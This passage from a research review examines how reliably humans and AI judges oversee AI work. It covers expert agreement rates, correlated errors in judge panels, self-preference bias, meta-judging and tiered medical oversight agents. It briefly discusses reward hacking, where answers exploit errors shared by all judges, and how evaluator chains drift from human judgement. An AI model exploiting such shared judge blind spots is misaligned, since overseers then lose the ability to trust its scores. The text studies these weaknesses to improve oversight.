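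*LAiW* suggests that its agreement scores were higher because the experts judging consultations relied more on an answer's fluency, which is easier to judge, than on its legal logic. The higher scores may therefore reflect a simpler standard instead of better legal judgement.

### Work of similar quality

Agreement can also fall because the AI has improved. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on professional tasks that take an expert seven hours on average, drawn from 44 occupations. Experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

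Each verdict H is 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between two experts was 70.8% on this measure. Agreement between the experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5 was 65.7%, after the researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often couldn't handle them. A grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so these figures are less impressive than they look.

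Both kinds of agreement were highest for the less capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weaker models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to win. Experts agreed less about stronger models because the two pieces of work were closer in quality, which made it harder to choose between them. Every model was given the same tasks, so longer or more specialized assignments can't explain the drop.

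Some of this fall would happen even if the graders' skill at telling good work from bad stayed the same, because chance agreement depends on how often each side wins. If there are no ties, two experts agree by chance 82% of the time when the AI wins 10% of comparisons, but 50% of the time when it wins half. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Raw agreement therefore tends to fall as AI approaches human quality, and would rise again if AI almost always won.

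The same problem affects the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI agents on freelance projects such as architectural drawings and video animations. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a client would accept the AI's work. But the best agent at the time completed only 2.5% of projects to that standard. If each evaluator accepted 3% of the work at random, they would agree 94.2% of the time. Eight months later, the best agent's success rate was 16%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. At that acceptance rate, chance agreement is only 73%, so the original 94.4% is weak evidence of how well evaluators agree on newer agents.

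When the evaluators had to choose between two AI deliverables or call a tie, they agreed only 56.9% of the time. They made opposite choices in 5.9% of cases, so in most disagreements one evaluator called a tie and the other had a preference. *Remote Labor Index* expects agreement on whether work is acceptable to fall as AI produces more complex work, and suggests using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

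Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of similar quality more directly by limiting the comparison to three systems of clearly different quality. Both experts and the judge model then agreed substantially more than they had on all six systems. How ties were counted mattered a great deal here too. The 55.0% figure treats a tie called by only one expert as a disagreement. With partial credit for those cases, they report 82.9%.

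If two outputs are almost equally good, disagreement about which is better may do little harm. The disagreement matters more when someone uses the verdicts to measure a small improvement. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts' ratings of the same work differed by 0.67 points on average, while the improvement they were trying to measure was 0.39 points.

### When a judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

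Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, compared a judge model with experts on research reports that AI had written after running its own experiments. The 50 participants had graduate degrees and relevant expertise. Each compared one pair of reports, with five people assigned to each of ten pairs. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. The judge also agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

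The judge could have gotten these results without understanding the reports better than the experts did. Suppose that one report in each pair is better and each expert independently picks it 70% of the time. Two experts then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. A judge that always picked the better report would agree with individual experts 70% of the time. A judge that picked it 95% of the time would agree with individual experts on 68% of pairs and with the majority of five experts on about 80%, which matches the observed results.

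But the same numbers could arise without either report being better. If 70% of experts prefer reports with a certain style, a judge that prefers the same style would score just as well. The judge's lead over the experts could also be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for its agreement runs from 54% to 80%. The study doesn't include easier reports, so it shows that agreement was low on hard material but not that difficulty lowered it.

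A judge that combines several models has a further advantage. In *LEXam* (2025), a study of law exams, agreement among three experts was 0.49 on weighted kappa, a measure that gives partial credit for similar scores. A panel of judge models came closer to the average of two experts' scores than the third expert did. This may be because combining the models canceled out some of their individual errors, whereas each expert judged alone.

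### Missing competence

Different overseers may find different cases hard. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied this with 1,600 summaries of news articles, which eight people and 17 models rated from 1 to 5 on four criteria. To separate a case that is hard to judge from a summary that is simply bad, they modeled the odds of each rating against the one below it:

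log [P(rating = c + 1) / P(rating = c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ is the severity of the criterion, and τ_c is how hard it is to move up from rating c. The model predicts a rating for each person or AI judge. A case counts as hard if the actual ratings are far from these predictions on average. For example, if the model predicts a 4 from each of two raters and they give a 3 and a 5, the average gap is 1.

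People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37. They agreed less about which cases were hard, with a correlation of 0.15. Limiting the comparison to the three human experts and the seven largest models improved agreement on quality but not on difficulty.

Whether models or people found more cases hard depended on the criterion. For consistency, meaning whether the summary fits the facts in the article, 75% of cases were hard for models and 51% for people. For coherence, meaning how well the summary holds together, the figures were 35% and 57%. One plausible reason is that small models lack the skill to check each fact, while people disagree about what makes a text coherent.

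This result seems to conflict with the legal philosophy study, where people and models had trouble with the same questions. But Zheng and colleagues compared broad questions and used leading models, while Cong and colleagues compared individual summaries and used models with at most 14 billion parameters. A vague question can cause disagreement among both people and models, whereas a task that requires a particular skill is hard only for overseers who lack it. Random variation in the ratings would also weaken the correlation between what people find difficult and what models find difficult.

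Researchers could isolate the effect of competence by comparing a judge's agreement with experts on questions it can and can't answer, without showing it the correct answers. In *QuArch* (2025), a test of knowledge about computer architecture, two judge models each matched experts on 90 of 100 answers, but this does not show whether harder questions are also harder to grade. The Thai study comes closer to isolating competence because eight of its judges had also taken the exam. Higher exam scores did not predict closer agreement with the examiners. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest exam score, 8 out of 30, yet its marks aligned most closely with those of the two lenient examiners. A judge that can see the reference answer may not need to be able to write a good answer itself.

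Specialist knowledge seems to matter more when there is no reference answer. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), specialists agreed with each other 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, but they agreed with a judge model, which is now old, only 64% and 60% of the time.

Hwang and colleagues found that their judge agreed with experts 65.0% of the time on questions near the experts' fields, but 57.3% of the time on questions the experts had written about topics they knew intimately. They conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. This is plausible, but the figures come from only 60 and 75 comparisons, respectively, and the two sets of comparisons used different questions and differed in one of the AI systems.

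### High agreement on hard material

Agreement can stay high on specialized material if graders have something definite to check against. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) covers questions about statutes, and *KCSAT-ML* (2026) covers problems from a national mathematics exam. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find formulas that explain scientific data. *PRBench* (2025) tests reasoning about high-stakes professional problems.

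| Study | What the graders could check against | Agreement between people | Agreement with the judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KCSAT-ML* | The correct answer | – | 99.3% (with a simple program) |
| *Beyond Case Law* | The official answer and the relevant law | κ = 0.88 | 88.3%, or κ = 0.74 |
| Huang and colleagues | Fixed checklists or a known formula | Similar to the judge's | κ = 0.77 to 0.84 |
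| *PRBench* | A list of criteria written for each task | κ = 0.59 | κ = 0.60 (best judges) |

The two people who graded the statute questions didn't need legal expertise, because they only had to compare each answer with the official one. The mathematics judge had an even simpler task. It had to recognize, for example, that "the answer is 35" matches 35. Its 99.3% figure excludes about a quarter of the outputs, because the program could not extract a final answer from them. Huang and colleagues' judge could run code to test the formulas, which made much of the checking mechanical.

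In all these cases, someone who understood the problem had already written the answer or the criteria, so the graders had less to decide. Written criteria don't guarantee agreement, though. Graders in *PRBench* only had to say whether a response met each criterion, but two experts still reached a kappa of just 0.59. A reference answer doesn't guarantee agreement either, as the Thai examiners' marks for question 2 show.

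Splitting up the judgement can help when a task has many steps. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a single judge model that assessed whole solutions agreed poorly with human labels on a set of 80 solutions. The researchers replaced it with one judge for the final answer and four that each looked for a different kind of faulty reasoning. The five judges reached an average F1 score of 0.93 on the same set. The researchers also used this set to develop the judges, so the score on new solutions may be lower.

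These proofs are also the closest these studies come to testing the effect of task length. None of the studies lengthened a task while keeping its criteria, required expertise and output quality the same. Longer tasks should produce more disagreement if each step adds a chance of error, but these data don't show how large that effect is.

### Agreement between levels

Nearly all these figures compare overseers at the same level. The Thai examiners never saw each other's marks, and the judge models in most of these studies graded the same outputs as the experts. Comparing a judge model with an expert can show whether the model could replace the expert, but not how often an expert reviewing the model's verdict would overturn it.

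One of the few figures for agreement between levels comes from *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026). A judge model graded answers about the EU's AI Act, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 decisions in a sample. With only 50 cases, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 6%. In two of the cases, the judge had given different verdicts on repeated runs. If the sample had included the other verdict in both cases, agreement would have been 96%.

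Hwang and colleagues showed experts the judge model's reasons for disagreeing with them about whether passages were relevant. The experts insisted on their original answer only 15% to 17% of the time. In the other cases, they switched to the model's answer or accepted it as a reasonable alternative. Experts were more likely to switch on questions merely near their field than on questions they had written themselves.

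Agreement between levels may therefore be much higher than agreement between separate judgements of the same work, because the second overseer sees the first one's reasons. The experiment doesn't show whether seeing those reasons led the experts to correct their mistakes or to abandon correct answers. It also covers only two levels. To find out whether agreement falls at higher levels of a hierarchy, researchers would need verdicts from at least three levels on the same easy and hard cases, and preferably the correct verdicts too.

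## Shared errors and judges of judges

A developer who doubts a judge model can ask several models and take the majority verdict, or ask another model to judge the judges. Both methods work best when the models make different mistakes, because models that share an error agree on it, and the human overseer gets no signal to look more closely. Several studies have measured how much AI models' errors overlap.

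### How many votes a panel is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used a panel of nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges read pairs of sentences from two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and said whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In a third dataset, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

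Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of MNLI items. The correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.603 and averaged 0.391 over all 36 pairs.

This average determines how many independent judges the panel is worth. Suppose each of k judges errs at the same rate, v is the variance of one judge's errors, and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The share of the panel that errs on an item then has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For n independent judges, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

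n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For Kohli's panel, n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing nine members of one family gives less information than interviewing nine strangers.

| Judges on the panel | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.391 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.68 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.19 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 | 1.22 |
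| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 2.56 | 1.25 |

A panel can't be worth more than 1/r independent votes, however many judges it has. At r = 0.391, the first five judges provide most of the possible benefit.

The effective number of votes doesn't translate directly into accuracy. Kohli therefore simulated judges that voted independently but made the same kinds of errors as the real judges, at the same rate for each level of difficulty. The table also includes RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers.

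| Items | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel barely beat its best member on MNLI and did worse than its best member on the other three. But nobody can pick the best judge without knowing the correct answers. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so someone who chose a judge at random would have gained about 4.5 points on average by switching to the panel.

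All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 290 of those (90.9%). When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore a useful sign that the judges are right, but a much weaker one than it would be if they were independent. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

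### Are these really shared mistakes?

Annotators' votes decide the "correct" label in the first three collections. All nine judges missed 51 of the MNLI items. On 22 of those, no label was chosen by half the annotators, and across all 51, an average of 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Some of these errors are therefore defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. The panel was also worth only two votes on RewardBench, but that result is harder to explain this way because the test has fixed correct answers.

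Differences in item difficulty could also produce correlated errors without any shared blind spots. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among MNLI items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty explains only a small part of the correlation. In another comparison, simulated panels of ten people, with each person's label drawn at random from the annotators' answers to that item, were worth 5.8 votes on MNLI. The simulated people had nothing in common except the items, so differences between items alone reduced the panel's worth by about four votes. A fair target for nine judges is therefore closer to six votes than to nine, and the AI panel still falls far short of it.

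Both comparisons measure difficulty by how much people disagree. An item that is easy for people but hard for every model counts as a shared blind spot, which seems right for overseers meant to replace people.

Asking the judges to reason step by step didn't help. The average correlation rose to 0.456, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

### Models that give the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions with several wrong options allow a stricter test of shared errors. If two models both answer incorrectly but choose different options, their disagreement can still reveal a problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

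| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company overlapped more, as did models of similar size or with the same architecture. But models from different companies can overlap too. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

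An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample answered incorrectly. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. Across the 160 questions, the actual shares were spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, so on some questions all 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

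Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. Questions that only one or two models missed may inflate this figure, since a small group is more likely to agree. Even so, shared errors clearly affected voting. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, and the average model scored about 75%.

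Every model may miss a question because the question is flawed, rather than because the models share a misconception. When Manrique and colleagues inspected the ten hardest questions, two required a document that the models had not received, and one contained a mistake. If the answer key is wrong, competent models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

### How shared errors distort a judge's scores

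Kim and colleagues also studied judges that use their own answers as the answer key for other models. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake, and marks a correct answer as wrong if its own answer was different. The table shows invented results for a judge that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and model both right | 55 | 77 |
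| Only the judge right | 25 | 3 |
| Only the model right | 5 | 13 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 4 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 3 |
| Model's true score | 60 | 90 |
| Score the judge gives | 64 | 81 |

Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, and underrated more accurate ones. Underrating matters more for scalable oversight, where the judge is often the weaker model. Training on such a judge's verdicts would penalize the stronger model for correct answers on questions the judge gets wrong.

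### CAPA, a measure of similarity between models

Two very accurate models agree often because both are usually right. To find out whether they also make similar mistakes, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

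If model 1 gives option o the probability p₁(o) and model 2 gives it p₂(o), their agreement on a question is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over all options. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the average of this sum over the questions.

The expected agreement, c_exp, describes two independent models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If every question has m options, and the models assign average probabilities of a₁ and a₂ to the correct one, then

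c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain. Expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 85% of questions, CAPA is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. A CAPA of 0 would mean they agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy. Because the formula counts shared successes as well as shared mistakes, a mixture of easy and hard questions also raises the score.

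Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They measured how similar the models were to the judges from answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Accuracy explained much of this, since more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

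In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Using a judge from another company would avoid this bias toward models in the same family, but not bias toward unrelated models that give similar answers.

Similarity also reduces the benefit of weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, the strong model gained more when it differed more from its supervisor. Goel and colleagues attribute this to each model having knowledge the other lacks, so the strong model can learn more from a supervisor whose knowledge differs from its own.

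### Does overlap grow with capability or difficulty?

The evidence that more capable models make more similar errors is fairly consistent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for company and, where known, architecture and size. On HELM, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average shared about 5 percentage points more of its errors with a typical partner, but on Hugging Face the difference was only about 1 point. Goel and colleagues compared more than 100 open-weight models with models of similar capability from other developers, and found that average CAPA rose with capability. In the Colombian law study, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

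Mistakes in the answer keys could cause part of this trend. If 2 of 100 questions have a wrong key, they make up 5% of the errors of a model that misses 40 questions, but 25% of the errors of a model that misses only 8. Strong models would then appear to share more errors because a larger fraction of their recorded errors are correct answers marked wrong. Both of the larger studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so neither shows whether the trend continues in newer models.

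Models can share fewer errors even as the correlation between their errors rises. Suppose two weak models each err on 40% of cases with a correlation of 0.3, and two strong models each err on 10% with a correlation of 0.6. Both weak models are wrong on 23.2% of cases, and both strong models on only 6.4%. But the second model also fails on 58% of the first model's errors in the weak pair and 64% in the strong pair, so a second check catches a smaller share of the first model's errors in the strong pair.

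There is much less evidence about difficulty. Kohli's panel was worth 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, compared with 2.18 overall. Of the 51 items that every judge missed, 36 were in the third of the sample where people disagreed most and only 5 in the third where they disagreed least. But judges would miss more hard items together even if their errors were independent, because each judge misses more of them. In this study, a "hard" item is also one whose correct label is disputed. The results suggest that errors overlap somewhat more on ambiguous items, but they don't show whether the overlap grows when a task gets longer or demands more expertise.

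### Detecting errors that nobody disputes

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tried to find shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They tested 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on true and false claims from five datasets.

Gorbett and colleagues show a model two opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, so the rate at which this happens is a lower limit on their rate of shared errors. They call this limit the consistency floor.

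The floor misses consistent errors. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, and the check catches the contradiction. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, and the check can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. A model trained to avoid contradicting itself will therefore pass the check more often without necessarily being right more often.

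In three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, depending on the dataset. The check could certify error rates of only 2% to 11%. In a fourth dataset, made up of simple factual statements, less than 3% were false. The models had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, so these rates may not apply to judges that can reason before answering.

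How often two models are wrong together depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation between their errors, as in the earlier calculations for two overseers. In one set of the researchers' tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. The benefit is small because about half of the shared errors would occur even if the models erred independently. If both models accept 20% of false claims, the lower correlation reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% would reduce them to 6.8%.

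Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its answer. Probes reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, but only because they were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

The researchers also trained a detector to rank claims that both models had accepted by how likely they were to be false. Given one false and one true claim, it ranked the false one higher 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% on a dataset it had not seen. On some unseen datasets, it did worse than chance. A probe trained simply to tell true claims from false ones did better on familiar data, at 90%. Reading both models' activations was no more useful than reading the better model's alone. The way two models agree seems to contain little information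 about whether they are wrong beyond what a good reading of one model provides.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that scores alone can never reveal an error shared by all judges. Let q be an answer's true quality, e the error common to all judges and u_j the error specific to judge j. Judge j's score is then

s_j = q + e + u_j

Suppose three judges each give an essay 8 points. The essay may deserve 8, or all three judges may have overrated it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish the two. Disagreement between the judges depends only on their individual errors u_j, and averaging reduces only those errors. To estimate the shared error e, a developer needs outside evidence, such as a program's actual output, or an assumption about how the judges err.

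Shared errors do more damage when a model generates many answers and the judges pick the best. If the errors in the panel's average score are independent between answers and follow a normal distribution with variance v, the largest error among K answers is roughly √(2v ln K). As K increases, so does the risk that the judges overrate the winning answer. In a test on school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab found that panels of five judges chose correct answers more often than single judges did, by 2.8 percentage points on average, and overrated the winning answer less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores didn't reliably find more correct answers than a plain average. The test was narrow because the model that generated the answers solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt.

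### What a meta-judge does

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys meta-judging methods. Depending on the method, the meta-judge receives the question, the answer, the marking rules and one or more judgements with their reasons. It can discard unreliable judgements, choose the best one, write a new verdict or produce data for training a better judge.

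In a multi-agent method that Yuran Li and colleagues published in 2025, several models score each judgement against a list of criteria. The method combines their scores by weighted average or majority vote, or has the models discuss the judgement until they reach a consensus. It keeps only judgements that score above a threshold.

Meta-Rewarding, another method from 2025, trains a single model in three roles. Its developers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

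1. As an actor, the model writes several answers to a question.
2. As a judge, it scores each answer several times. Preferences between high-scoring and low-scoring answers become training data for the actor.
3. As a meta-judge, it compares pairs of judgements on the same answer, concentrating on answers whose scores varied most. Preferences between judgements become training data for the judge.

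The meta-judge sees each pair of judgements in both orders, to reduce its bias toward one position. The developers convert its choices into Elo scores for the judgements, then repeat the process with the improved model.

Self-Rationalization (2024) also trains a judge on its own better and worse judgements. It can identify the better ones using a meta-judge, a majority vote or correct answers. Chiyu Ma and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using a panel's judgements without further training. In "Select", a meta-judge picks one of the judgements, and in "Conclude", it combines them into a new verdict.

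### Which gains survive the objection

Silva and colleagues consider meta-judging promising but also make the main objection to it, which is that models share biases and a meta-judge mostly checks whether a judgement is internally consistent, not whether it is true. Afrin and Shihab's proof supports this objection when the meta-judge only combines scores. The proof doesn't apply in the same way when the meta-judge rereads the work, because the work may contain evidence that the judges overlooked. A fair test of whether the meta-judge notices this evidence needs a standard of correctness that doesn't come from similar models.

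| Method | Reported result | What the result was measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent meta-judging (2025) | Precision up by more than 15%, and by 8% compared with a single meta-judge | Labels from JudgeBench, a test of judge models |
| Meta-Rewarding (2025) | Win rate up from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard | Preferences of another judge model |
| Self-Rationalization (2024) | Reasons preferred in 62% of comparisons; more accurate scores | Preferences, and tests of judge models |
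| Select and Conclude (2025) | Consistency similar to a single judge's, with slightly less position bias | Whether verdicts change when irrelevant features change |

The multi-agent result is the most credible, because its labels don't come from the meta-judges. But precision is the share of accepted judgements that are correct, so it doesn't reflect how many correct judgements the filter discards. A strict filter could reach high precision by accepting only easy cases. The experiment also included only 350 judgements.

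The win rates for Meta-Rewarding are much weaker evidence about truth. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use a language model as judge, so the win rates show that the trained model learned to write answers another model preferred. Those answers may have been better, since the outside judge took no part in the training, but the two models could also share a preference for a certain style. The win rates also measure the effect of the whole training process, including the model's judging of its own answers.

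Comparing the trained judge's verdicts with those of people provides better evidence. Silva and colleagues report that a judge trained with Meta-Rewarding agreed with human evaluators more often than one trained with an earlier method that had no meta-judge, although the improvement shrank in later rounds. The meta-judge still favored answers in certain positions, and the judge gave too many high scores and improved little at evaluating answers it had not written. This last weakness is serious for oversight because the judge usually has to evaluate another model's work.

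The objection is much weaker when Self-Rationalization uses correct answers to select its training data, but those answers then replace the meta-judge. DeepSeek's meta-verifier for proofs is a stronger case for meta-judging because it can check a reported error without a correct proof to compare against.

The results for Select and Conclude mainly concern consistency. Consistency has some value, because a judge that reverses its verdict when the answers switch places must be wrong at least once if one answer is better. A meta-judge that removes such reversals removes some errors, but it can also settle on the same wrong verdict in both orders.

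### Drift in chains of evaluators

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, warn of "meta-evaluation drift". If one model evaluates another and a third evaluates that evaluation, the chain can become more internally consistent while moving away from human judgement. A preference the models share, such as for fluent writing over accuracy, may get stronger at each level. These errors all favour the same kind of answer, unlike those in the chains of command described earlier, where each level flipped a verdict at random and the errors could partly cancel out.

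An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 70% of a judge's verdicts are correct, and the wrong ones have more fluent explanations. Each meta-judge in a chain discards the verdicts it finds unconvincing and passes the rest to the next. In one chain, every meta-judge values fluency and accepts 90% of the wrong verdicts but only 70% of the correct ones. In the other, every meta-judge recognizes accuracy and accepts 90% of the correct verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones.

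| Level | Fluency chain: verdicts accepted | Fluency chain: accepted verdicts that are correct | Accuracy chain: verdicts accepted | Accuracy chain: accepted verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First meta-judge | 76% | 64% | 84% | 75% |
| Second meta-judge | 77% | 59% | 85% | 79% |
| Third meta-judge | 78% | 52% | 86% | 83% |

Agreement between levels rises in both chains because each level removes the verdicts that the next would also have rejected. Someone who saw only the acceptance rates could not tell which chain was getting worse. Ulurmak and Kurban make a conceptual argument and do not measure drift, so it remains unknown how often or how quickly real chains drift.

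## Layered review at work

Few researchers have followed verdicts through a whole chain of overseers, but some organizations already review work in layers. Scientific conferences put committee chairs above expert reviewers, and software companies now let AI agents review code before, or instead of, people. The evidence from these two settings comes mostly from observing real decisions, while the evidence on tiered medical AI comes mostly from simulated cases and the evidence on tired reviewers from a mathematical model.

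### Medical AI in three tiers

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a system of tiers with escalation in which language models check medical requests for safety:

1. A recruiter model decides which experts the case needs, such as a pharmacist or an ethicist. A router model assigns them to tiers, with at most three agents in tier 1, two in tier 2 and one in tier 3.
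2. Each agent in the lowest tier rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical, gives its confidence in that rating and its reasons, and recommends for or against escalation.
3. Agents in the same tier discuss the case for up to three turns and look for a consensus on the risk and on escalation.
4. If the consensus or even one agent favors escalation, the tier proposes it to the next tier, which can accept the case or return it with feedback.
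5. A final model reads all the opinions and discussions and writes the verdict.

In one case, a physician asked for a short text message apologizing to a dialysis patient for prescribing the wrong medication. The agents in tiers 1 and 2 rated the risk as high. The final verdict raised the rating to critical and called for an immediate investigation. The "experts" are all general-purpose models with different instructions, and the system cannot add more if a case proves harder than the router predicted.

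The next tier accepted 85.0% of escalations from tier 1 and 70.1% of those from tier 2, so agreement was lower at the higher step. Agreement figures for two successive steps of one hierarchy are rare, but these cover only whether a case should move up, not how risky it is. The cases that reached the second step had also passed a filter and were probably harder, and nobody checked which rejections were right.

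Kim and colleagues compared the tiered system with ten alternatives, including single models, majority votes and debates. For each test, the table shows the best alternative's score, followed by the tiered system's score.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answers to risky medical prompts | 60.6% → 64.6% | 50.1% → 58.3% | 50.4% → 55.1% |
| Questions about physical and mental health | 91.3% → 92.0% | 92.1% → 93.4% | 90.1% → 90.1% |
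| Ethical decisions in triage | 57.1% → 62.0% | 54.5% → 57.9% | 60.4% → 62.2% |
| Resistance to misleading images | 89.2% → 90.3% | 79.5% → 80.0% | 69.0% → 70.1% |

This is a demanding comparison because it sets the tiered system against the best of ten rivals on each test. Still, many of the leads are smaller than the variation between runs, and the triage test has only 62 scenarios, so a 4.9-point lead is a difference of about three scenarios. On a fifth test, which measures whether models refuse harmful medical requests, the tiered system came first with only one of the three models.

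The tiered system also scored over 3.2% higher than versions that put every agent in the same tier, but only slightly higher than a single model playing all the roles. Removing the three tier 1 agents lowered safety the most, and removing the one tier 3 agent lowered it the least. Kim and colleagues conclude that the first tier is the critical filter, but removing it also takes away more opinions than removing tier 3. Better evidence for a strong first tier is that putting the most capable models there worked almost as well as using them everywhere, while putting them at the top worked less well.

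Discussion within and between tiers raised the score on the refusal test from 4.81 to 4.93 out of 5. The experiments that removed tiers used the same test. The paper describes lower scores on this test as safer but treats higher scores as better, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale.

### When the agents ask for a doctor

The system can also request human review. Its agents were typically more confident, not less, in the cases where it did. Most ratings with a confidence above about 0.90 were for cases the system classified as high or critical risk.

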